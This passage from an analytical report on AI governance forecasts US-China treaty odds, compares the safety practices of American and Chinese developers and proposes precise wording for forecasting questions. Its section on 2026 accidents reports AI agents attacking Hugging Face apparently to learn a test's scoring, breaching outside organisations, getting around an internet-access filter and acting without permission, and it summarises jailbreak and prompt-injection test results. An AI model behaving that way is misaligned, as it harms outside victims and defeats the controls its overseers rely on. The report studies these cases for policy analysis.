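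On a generous reading, the forecast for compulsory reporting was too low. In October 2023, months after the workshop, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, although President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The June 2026 order against Anthropic applied export controls to models but did not forbid companies from publishing weights, so it differs from what the participants had in mind.

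Participants thought a moderate AI catastrophe would make governments much more willing to act. They put the chance of US limits on computing power by 2025 at 10% without one and 30% with one. The bar for "moderate" was low, requiring only a disaster, or several within 30 days, that led a senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern. Participants gave such a catastrophe an 80% chance by 2030.

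They also expected limits on computing power to make the race more crowded, because the largest companies could no longer pull ahead by using more chips. They put the chance of more than ten developers at the frontier in 2030 at 51% without limits and 68% with them. The group that studied this question still thought the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh the harm from a closer race.

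### Forecasts of a US-China treaty

The workshop gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 that let each see the other's large training runs. Later forecasts on Metaculus have been similar. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers any treaty that controls or monitors AI development. Another question, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, is about whether both countries will have signed one:

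| Wording | Date of the copy | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party to a treaty | October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Party to a treaty | July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Party to a treaty | August 2025 | 16% | 25% | not shown |
| Signed a treaty | January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Signed a treaty | August 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |

The August figures come from Metaculus' question collection *Forecasting AI Futures*. Signing should be more likely than becoming a party, because a country can sign a treaty and never ratify it. In the United States, ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. But each question had fewer than 30 forecasters in August 2025, and probably not the same ones, so the difference of ten percentage points between the forecasts for 2030 may have other causes too.

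The most recent forecast is about a stronger agreement. On 4 June 2026, 144 Metaculus forecasters gave a 9% chance that the two countries would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. This is compatible with the older 16% forecast, because the older question allows more time and also counts a treaty that only monitors development.

An international body looks more likely. Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* was at 35% in July 2026. The organisation must include at least three members of the G7 group of rich democracies, but these could be Canada, France and Japan. A body without the United States or China would have no authority over the leading developers, and little effect on their pace unless it controlled something they needed.

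### What the US-China dialogue has produced

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to hold regular AI talks, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the next exchange was due by November. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

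The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military operations on its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency was less specific. It reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

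Xi and President Biden set a precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this declaration was not a formal agreement. The 2026 understanding covers more kinds of military action, but Bessent described no text or inspections. An officer could satisfy it by approving an AI system's targets in a few seconds. The understanding might reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it would not slow the development of either country's models or count as a treaty on Metaculus.

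The incident channel could do more for safety, but both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. They would then have to agree on which incidents to warn each other about, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. One likely reason for a warning is an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan expects the channel to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

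The United States has only part of what Triolo describes, because its reporting laws are state laws and its federal arrangements are largely voluntary. Companies may also hesitate to report a failure if the details could reach a foreign rival. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, but only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

In Shenzhen, neither Trump nor Xi announced a limit on training or releasing AI models. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump used the summit to reject global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety. VOA reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said at a panel discussion that the September summit's results might already be close to the most that the U.S.-China relationship allows. He thinks China is close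 enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder for the two countries to agree on anything that would preserve the American lead.

The dialogue is therefore a weak reason to raise the forecast for a treaty. Regular talks make a later agreement easier to negotiate, but Trump's rejection of global rules makes one less likely while he is president. More evidence may come in December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

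### Why verification matters

A treaty that nobody can check may slow only the country that obeys it. If both countries promise to keep training below 10²⁷ operations but China secretly exceeds that limit, the outcome matches the worst row of the cap example. American leaders who expect this will refuse to sign, or will sign and prepare to cheat too. Chinese leaders have the same reason to distrust the United States.

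A simple calculation shows how good the checks have to be. Suppose a government gains g from cheating if it escapes detection and loses c if others catch it, and the chance of detection is d. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

d × c ≥ (1 − d) × g, which simplifies to d ≥ g / (g + c)

In an invented example, a government gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if it is caught, so inspectors need a 33% chance of catching it to deter cheating. If the government believes superintelligence would bring it military dominance and puts the gain at 100, they need an 83% chance. The more valuable both sides think superintelligence is, the stricter inspections must be, and the more secrets each side has to expose to the other's inspectors. Inspectors also have to find a forbidden training run before it finishes, because a government that already has the model may care little about being caught.

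How easily inspectors can find a run depends on its size. The following figures assume a run that lasts a year, Nvidia H100 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and 1.4 kilowatts of electricity per chip, including cooling:

| Size of the run | H100 chips needed | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ operations | about 790,000 | 1.1 gigawatts |
| 10²⁶ operations | about 7,900 | 11 megawatts |
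| 10²⁴ operations | about 80 | 0.1 megawatts |

The largest of these runs would need about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces, so satellites and electricity records would probably reveal the site. The smallest would fit in an ordinary server room. A treaty with a high cap is therefore easier to verify, but it allows more dangerous systems.

In the 2023 workshop's scenario of a lasting pause, the United States leads an international ban on runs above a high cap of 10²⁸ operations. China resists at first but joins to gain access to advanced chips. These chips have built-in features that let inspectors track them, monitor their use and switch them off remotely. In November 2026, by contrast, the United States further restricted China's access to chips without offering to restore it if China accepted limits.

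*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much stricter arrangement, led by the United States and China. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, with limits on training and inspectors who track chips and check how people use them. It would also ban some research, because any fixed cap on computing power weakens as better methods let developers do more with the same amount. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would need only 10²⁴ within seven years, and inspectors would have to find 80 chips instead of 7,900.

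Research is much harder to inspect than chips, because a few people can do it on small computers and keep the results secret. Limits on release are the easiest to check, since anyone can see whether a model is publicly available. But a country could comply with a treaty on release while its developers used increasingly powerful models in private. Whether a treaty would slow AI depends more on the size of the cap and the inspectors' right to enter data centres than on the fact that two countries signed it.

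## Does a developer's country predict how carefully it works?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that the best American companies publish much more about their safety work than Chinese or European ones, and that their models refuse more dangerous requests. But the most and least careful American companies are further apart than the American and Chinese averages, and nobody can yet compare how often each country's systems cause accidents. The evidence is therefore too limited to support the common assumption that either an American or a Chinese leader would build AI more safely than the other.

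### Three meanings of "safer"

An accident happens when an AI system does harm that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as breaking into a real company's network during a test. Misuse happens when someone uses a working system to help with a crime or an attack. Abuse by the developer's own state happens when that state uses a working system for censorship, mass surveillance or unlawful killing.

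A country could do well on one of these and badly on another. A government with tight control over its developers might keep criminals away from their models but still use the models against dissidents. Publishing a model's weights makes misuse easier, but it also lets outside researchers look for faults that could cause accidents. A forecaster who thinks AI would be safer under American leadership should therefore say which harm she means.

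### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded the domains they knew about, each deciding how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

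| Developer | Country | Overall score | Published safety framework | Published tests for dangerous capabilities | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | yes | yes | B− |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | yes | yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | yes | yes | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | yes | yes | D− |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | no | no details | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | no | no | C− |
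| xAI | US | 0.65 | yes | some | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | no | no | D− |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | no | no | F |

Google DeepMind counts as American here because Google owns it, although its headquarters are in London.

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of 1.04 points. Anthropic and xAI, both American, are 2.01 points apart. The American company scores higher in 13 of the 15 possible pairings of an American company with a Chinese one, and both exceptions involve xAI. Country accounts for about 43% of the variance in these eight scores, and differences between companies in the same country account for the rest. Knowing only where a company is based would therefore help a forecaster guess its score, but for an American company the guess could easily be off by a full point.

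Some of the difference between countries may be a difference between leaders and followers. The three highest scorers also have some of the best models, while xAI and Mistral have lower scores and weaker models. Money matters too, and Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. In the race model, a leader can take more precautions. If this explains the gap, a Chinese developer that took the lead might become more careful, and the American companies it overtook might become less careful.

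A developer's score can also change within months, while its country stays the same. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a ranking with xAI fourth, Z.ai fifth and Meta sixth. Six months later, Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. The reviewers noticed that Meta had begun to take the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change in its leadership.

The index has a few weaknesses as a comparison of countries. Ten of its 37 indicators measure information sharing, and some cover schemes run by the G7 and the EU, which Chinese companies have less reason to join. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law to reduce this bias. The institute itself campaigns for strict limits on AI, and one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The index also leaves out Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 was one of the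 strongest Chinese models of 2026.

The American advantage is largest in risk assessment, where three American companies got C+ and all three Chinese companies failed. It is much smaller in current harms, which covers test results, privacy, known incidents and military use, and where Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI. Since the current harms grade depends more on how products behave and less on what companies write about them, the overall scores probably exaggerate how well nationality predicts harm.

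### Safety frameworks and tests before release

In a safety framework, a company explains which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. All five American companies in the index have one, and none of the other four does. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies, including Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada, but none from China or the EU. But the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

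Companies promise less in these documents than they used to. Google DeepMind widened the range of risks its framework covers (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*), but the index's reviewers concluded that the company had in effect dropped its earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta weakened theirs too. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) described a voluntary system eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

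Some of the weaker pledges depend on whether competitors take similar precautions. If a Chinese company caught up without a framework, American companies could have a reason under their own rules to relax their precautions. This makes it harder to treat American caution as a fixed national trait.

Tests for dangerous capabilities differ more between countries. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts test whether Claude Opus 4.7 could help someone make known weapons. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's answers on laboratory problems with answers from people with doctorates. Meta concluded that its Muse Spark model posed a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and a moderate or lower risk with them. xAI published scores for Grok 4.1 but did not assign the model a risk level.

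The institute found no such tests for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Z.ai said it had released the same version of GLM-5 that it had tested for safety, but gave no details. It published the model's score of 43.2% on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, but as evidence of the model's ability rather than its risk.

The American tests also have gaps. The reviewers found almost no independent checks of the companies' evaluations. OpenAI finished external testing only after its own staff had used the model widely, which is late if a model is most dangerous when it can act inside its developer's systems.

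### Resistance to misuse

In its 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks to ask DeepSeek's models and American models for help with phishing, malware and similar activities. DeepSeek's models complied in 95 to 100% of tests and the American models in 5 to 12%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

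In July 2026, CAISI reported much better results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, although its tests were not identical to those of 2025:

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious hacking requests | It refused most, even with a jailbreak |
| 10 tasks that involve building software exploits | It never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | It answered fewer than other Chinese models, but far more than American ones |
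| 31 public attacks that hide instructions in emails, calendars or documents | None succeeded |
| Automated search for new hidden instructions | It held out longer than other open models, but not as long as closed American ones |

These results suggest that Chinese developers differ a lot from each other. A single national ranking also hides how much one model can vary, since GLM-5.2 resisted some kinds of misuse well and others not at all.

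CAISI's method affects the comparison because it ran the Chinese models on its own servers but tested the American ones with the companies' extra filters switched on. Z.ai's own service might have blocked more requests than the bare model did. But attackers can remove the refusals from a downloaded model, so CAISI treats its results as a minimum for how easy misuse is. CAISI also has a stake in the outcome, since NIST, the standards agency that houses it, describes it as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI.

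Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI risks and promotes safety practices in China, has found something similar. It probably needs the goodwill of Chinese developers, so it has little reason to flatter their American rivals. Concordia tracks models from 15 developers for risks in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, risk stayed low and stable for the GPT and Claude models, but rose and then fell for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. Concordia's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety from loss of control had stagnated, and in August that Concordia's risk measures had risen severalfold.

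### Who publishes the weights

Open release is the clearest difference in practice between the two countries, and it mainly affects misuse. *Red Lines* (2026), an American think-tank report written from a national security viewpoint, counts at least seven Chinese developers of capable open-weight systems.

Chinese companies have begun to behave differently from each other. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Z.ai used the time to test the model with vetted security partners, though two weeks gives defenders only a little time to prepare. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models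 most capable of hacking and have set no end date for this restriction.

The Chinese government could change every Chinese company's practice at once. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. But according to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and one option was to forbid public release. China had new export controls on AI by late October, though Concordia AI did not expect them to end open-weight releases.

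Open weights also have a safety benefit that the index's scores hardly reflect. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers without asking Z.ai, but outsiders can study a closed American model only as far as its developer allows.

### The accidents of 2026

A simple count of the known cases in which AI agents broke into outside systems would make American developers look less careful than others. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations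 during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

In at least one known case in China, an Alibaba agent acted without permission. The index includes this case in its evidence, and reviewers credited Alibaba with dealing with it properly.

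The count is unfair because it includes only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each have ten incidents. The American developer notices eight and discloses six of them, while the Chinese developer notices five and discloses one. The American developer would look six times as accident-prone. Victims can also disclose attacks, but they may not know whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed an attack before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source.

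Even a complete count would be hard to interpret. American agents are better at hacking, so some Chinese agents may have tried to break out and failed. Companies also run different numbers of agents, so a fair comparison would divide each company's incidents by the hours its agents spent with access to tools. No developer seems to publish that figure.

The incidents do show that publishing a framework and many tests doesn't prevent accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores in the index, and both had serious failures within two months of its evidence cut-off.

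### Abuse by the developer's own state

The strongest reason to think a developer's country matters is that the developer must follow its government's laws. iHLS, a security news site, reported that CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek found censorship that matched Chinese government narratives. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals limit what companies and scientists can do, and that parts of the official idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A model could pass a Chinese safety review partly because it refuses to discuss subjects the Party wants to suppress.

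American developers can refuse their government more openly, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. But the Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, while xAI and Mistral also seek defence work. News reports linked Claude to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed about 120 children. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know how the military had used Claude. American officials accuse DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba of supporting the Chinese military, which Z.ai and Alibaba deny.

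A company's right to refuse a customer protects people only if the company knows what that customer is doing. The answer also depends on whose safety is at stake, because a government that respects its own citizens' rights may still use AI against foreigners.

### How Chinese rules work

Before a Chinese company offers a chatbot to the public, it has to assess the system's security and file its algorithm with the authorities. It must also label AI-generated content, record where its training data came from, and make sure the model refuses certain requests. Officials can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover, and can suspend the service or have it removed from app stores.

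The details come from technical standards that are formally voluntary. One of them, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to carry out the security assessment. Regulators use it to judge whether a company has met its legal duties, so companies have little choice but to follow it.

These rules mainly cover content, data and consumer protection. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule or standard that explicitly addresses risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons or loss of control. A Shenzhen regulation requires developers to assess high-risk applications in advance, but it does not apply to Z.ai in Beijing or to DeepSeek and Alibaba in Zhejiang. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangers, but calls for tests of hacking only. The revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but gives developers no new duties, according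 to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

Rules on AI companions show the strength and limits of this approach. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains that the final version forbids companies to offer minors a virtual partner or family member. But the draft covered only services for the public in mainland China, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. It excluded products for foreign users and companies' internal systems. A rule with the same scope would not cover an agent that escaped during a company's own research.

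China's official guidance goes further than its law. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a leading standards body released in September 2025, shows growing concern about the abuse of open models and loss of control (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). It recommends regular testing but has no legal force. A third version followed a year later. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping spoke of AI "loss of control" for the first known time, though the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, questions whether he meant it as AI safety researchers do. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that one major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon.

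Chinese companies may do safety work that outsiders can't see because they report it to regulators instead of publishing it. This is a fair objection to the index. It applies less to catastrophic risks, since the compulsory assessments don't explicitly cover them, and a company that tested for them anyway would have an obvious reason to publish good results. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds a gap in the United States too, where no single institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions.

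### Questions about practice

A forecaster who cares about safety can ask about these practices directly:

| Question | Starting point |
|---|---|
| How many of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai will publish a risk assessment that covers biology, hacking and loss of control by the end of 2027? | By June 2026, none of the three in the index had |
| Will another Chinese developer delay a model's weights for safety testing by the end of 2027? | Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks |
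| Will CAISI find that a new Chinese model answers no more sensitive biology questions than American ones? | GLM-5.2 answered far more |
| Will Mistral publish a safety framework by the end of 2027? | It had none in June 2026 |
| Will Anthropic, OpenAI or Google release a flagship model without publishing tests for dangerous capabilities? | All three published them for the models in the index |
| Will a Chinese developer disclose that its agent broke into an outside organisation? | American developers disclosed several cases in 2026 |

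China's own testing programme is another source of evidence. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) invited companies to register models for safety assessments in June and July 2026, and planned to issue certificates and publish the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Registration is voluntary, so the number of companies that take part would be informative, as would their scores.

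A forecaster can learn more from the answers to such questions than from a developer's nationality, as an invented example shows. Suppose a leading developer has a 4% chance of causing a serious accident in a year if it tests its models thoroughly, and an 8% chance if it doesn't. The forecaster thinks an American leader would be 90% likely to test thoroughly, and a Chinese one 40% likely. Her estimate of the accident risk is then 4.4% for an American leader (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 8) and 6.4% for a Chinese one (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 8). That is a difference of 2 percentage points, compared with 4 between a leader she knows tests thoroughly and one she knows doesn't.

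The example assumes that testing is all that matters for accidents. It also assumes that she can recognise thorough testing, and xAI's low score shows that a company can publish a framework without doing much else. Questions about outside testers' results are therefore better than questions about whether a company has published a framework. A forecaster who worries about abuse by the state still needs to consider nationality, because a model that passes every test is also more useful to the government that controls its developer.

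## Writing national questions so that they can be settled

Nationality may be a weak guide to how carefully a developer works, but it still affects which government has power over the technology, so forecasters will keep asking which country leads. Many would ask, "Will China lead in AI by 2028?", which nobody could settle because its terms are ambiguous. "China" could mean the Chinese government or companies with Chinese owners. "Lead" could refer to the best model, the most chips or the most users. "By 2028" could mean before the year starts or before it ends, and it is unclear whether one day in first place is enough.

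Honest judges have already disagreed in this way, as Metaculus and Epoch AI did over whether China had any frontier models. Loose wording can also cost a good forecaster money. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, prediction market traders have a slang word for someone who foresees what happens but loses the bet on a technicality.

### What makes a developer Chinese

Some rules at Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on future events, specify little. One set of terms defines an organisation as any group that has created a large language model. Another, *AISPIKE*, allows contracts on models from a given country without explaining how to decide which country a model is from. If an American company took an open-weight model from Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained it a little further and reached first place, the terms would not settle whether the model was American or Chinese.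 One solution is to credit the organisation that did most of the computation, including the training of any earlier model that the new one builds on.

The question writer then has to choose a test of nationality, and each of the obvious ones gives an odd answer in some real case:

| Test | A case where it gives an odd answer |
|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Alibaba's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands |
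| Headquarters | Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google owns it |
| Ownership | Tencent's largest shareholder is a Dutch investment company |
| Where the staff work | Google DeepMind has large research teams in both Britain and the United States |
| Location of the computing power | Moonshot trains mostly on rented chips outside China |

Many questions combine several tests of a developer's nationality. RAND's question on Chatbot Arena counted a developer as Chinese if it met any one of three conditions, on headquarters, place of work and ownership. The rule on Polymarket Explorer is stricter because it excludes companies that are not headquartered in China, as well as those "not primarily owned or operating within the Chinese technology ecosystem". A company with its head office in Singapore and its engineers in Beijing would therefore count as Chinese under RAND's rule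 but not Polymarket's.

The AI agent Manus is close to that example. A Chinese start-up built it, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta. Under Polymarket's rule, the company stopped counting as Chinese when it moved. Under RAND's, it would have counted as Chinese for as long as most of its work on language models, or half of its ownership, remained on the mainland. Outsiders can't easily check either condition. Manus also relied heavily on other companies' models, so a question limited to developers of leading models would leave it out.

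If meeting any one test is enough to assign a developer to a country, Google DeepMind is both British, by headquarters, and American, by ownership. This is fine in a yes-or-no question about one country. But if forecasters have to divide 100% among several countries, each developer must belong to exactly one of them.

The location of the ultimate parent company's headquarters would be a workable single test of a model's nationality. Anyone can look it up, and it makes Google DeepMind American and Alibaba and Moonshot Chinese. To stop a company from changing the answer by moving its headquarters, the rule could use the parent's location two years before the model's release. Manus would then have counted as Chinese until two years after its move.

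### What counts as leading

Three market pages cover whether a Chinese model will be first on Chatbot Arena, but their rules treat ties differently. Polymarket's contract resolves yes only if a Chinese model scores higher than every other model. The contract in Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?*, which uses Kalshi's rules, goes by rank instead of score, and the Chinese model must hold first place alone or share it only with other Chinese models. In Accrue's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?*, a tie with an American model was enough.

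The difference between rank and score matters because Chatbot Arena has given models the same rank when their scores were too close to separate statistically. If a Chinese model scored 1,510, an American one scored 1,505, and both ranked first, Polymarket's contract would resolve as yes and Kalshi's as no. On 8 June 2026, traders gave Kalshi's contract a 12% chance of resolving as yes. Both contracts use the leaderboard with "style control", an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, switched off. A question that doesn't specify this setting could also be disputed.

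A model can also take first place for a few days between two American releases. In the race model, a lasting lead matters much more than a brief one, so a rule that checks the ranking at the end of each of several consecutive months would be more useful than one that counts first place at any single moment.

The source chosen to settle a question may not last until the deadline. Several questions in *AI safety forecasting questions* refer to leaderboards on Papers with Code, a website that closed in 2025, two years after the list came out. The rules of Polymarket's *Best Chinese AI Company end of May?* keep the market open if Chatbot Arena goes offline temporarily, and switch to "another resolution source" if the site disappears for good. The rules don't name that source, so traders would be betting partly on Polymarket's choice. Naming the replacement in advance is better.

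With these choices, the original question becomes: "Will a Chinese developer's model have the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of three consecutive months in 2028?" The small print could be:

| Part of the question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Developer | The organisation that did most of the computation, including for any earlier model it built on |
| Chinese | Its ultimate parent had its headquarters in mainland China two years before the model's release, or at its founding if that was later |
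| Highest score | Strictly above every model from elsewhere, so a tie doesn't count |
| Source | The scores that Epoch AI shows on the last day of each month, ignoring later revisions |
| Dates | The three months must all fall between January and December 2028 |
| If the index closes | Use the Artificial Analysis ranking, and if that has closed too, a panel of three people named in advance |

Forecasters could settle this question, but it covers less than the original. It leaves out chips, users, military systems and any model that a developer keeps private.

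### What counts as state control

"Will the US government nationalize AI?" has the same problems. It is also harder to settle because government control can take several forms, from a large contract to outright ownership, rather than being a number on a leaderboard.

Questions about government control are easiest to settle when they are about ownership. Kalshi's *COMPANYSTAKE*, the terms for contracts on whether a body such as a government will take a stake in a company, sets a percentage and lists its sources in order, starting with official announcements and filings. It includes indirect holdings and excludes loans. Under its rules, a 9.9% stake would not satisfy a threshold of "at least 10%". Manifold's *US govt owns >=5% equity in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta* lacks this precision, and its creator is unsure how to treat complicated kinds of ownership. But an equity share is a poor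 measure of control, as the US government's stake in Intel shows.

Definitions of control are closer to what forecasters care about, but they can include events that nobody had in mind. In Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?*, functional control includes the power to override the company's leadership on deploying AI models. Read literally, that might cover the June 2026 export order, which most people would not call a seizure of the company. The order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for less than three weeks.

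A better version might ask: "Before 1 January 2031, will the US federal government lead the development of a frontier AI model?" It could use the two tests from the workshop on government-led projects:

| Part of the question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Frontier model | In the top ten of the Epoch Capabilities Index on release, or judged equally capable by the panel if unreleased |
| Lead | The government has authority to decide when training starts or stops, and acquires the finished model |
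| Duration | The authority lasts for at least 90 days |
| What doesn't count | Buying access, owning shares without this authority, limiting only release or export, or threatening to take control |
| Evidence | A published law, order, contract or company filing, or matching reports from two named news agencies |
| Unclear cases | A panel named in advance gives its best estimate within 60 days |

### How the nationalization markets differ

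Manifold, where people trade with play money, has many markets on nationalization. One of them, *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized*, resolves as yes if leading news networks or the government call an event a nationalization, or if a new government project becomes the country's leading AI laboratory. A relationship like the one between the government and its military contractors doesn't count. The resolution can therefore depend on which words journalists choose. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, Fortune speculated that using the Defense Production Act on Anthropic would have been "a sort of soft nationalization". A few headlines like that could start a dispute over how the market should resolve, even if Anthropic stayed private.

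Another market on the same page resolves as yes if the government nationalizes OpenAI or uses the Defense Production Act on it by the middle of 2030. A single order under the Act to supply a model would be enough, even if OpenAI kept its owners, managers and research plans.

Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* distinguishes "hard" nationalization, which means majority ownership or comprehensive control, from "soft" nationalization. The soft form requires conditions from two of three lists, which cover management, operations and finance. A permanent government liaison with broad oversight, together with a federal licence for large training runs, would be enough, so a strict regulator could meet the soft criteria without taking over any company. These criteria mistakenly refer to OpenAI by name, although they apply to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as well.

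The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the broadest question in 2024, and Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"* copies it. It counts any single government project in either country worth at least $10 billion. Nationalizing a laboratory worth more than that would count, and so would forcing smaller ones to merge, but scattered research grants would not. One trader remarked that $10 billion "is nothing". A state-funded data centre with no authority over any company might count.

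These were the prices at roughly matching dates:

| Event, shortened | Winter 2024–25 | July to September 2025 | 2026 | Latest number of traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft nationalization of any frontier company before 2030 | 78% | 78% | | 9 |
| Hard nationalization of any frontier company before 2030 | 45% | 47% | | 9 |
| A top US laboratory nationalized by 2030 | 42% | | 65% (June) | 39 |
| US government control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030 | 37% | | 21% (February) | 88 |
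| First US laboratory nationalized by 2030, contractor-like relations excluded | 31% | | | 3 |
| OpenAI nationalized, or the Defense Production Act applied to it, by mid-2030 | 31% | | | not shown |
| US ownership or control of a major laboratory before 2029 | | 23% | | 9 |
| Carlini's $10 billion project by 2030 | | 77% | 77% (April) | 7 |

The soft and hard versions give the cleanest evidence on wording, because they were on the same page on the same day and probably attracted the same few traders. The gap between them was 33 percentage points in January 2025 and 31 in September, so the definition of nationalization made a large difference to these traders.

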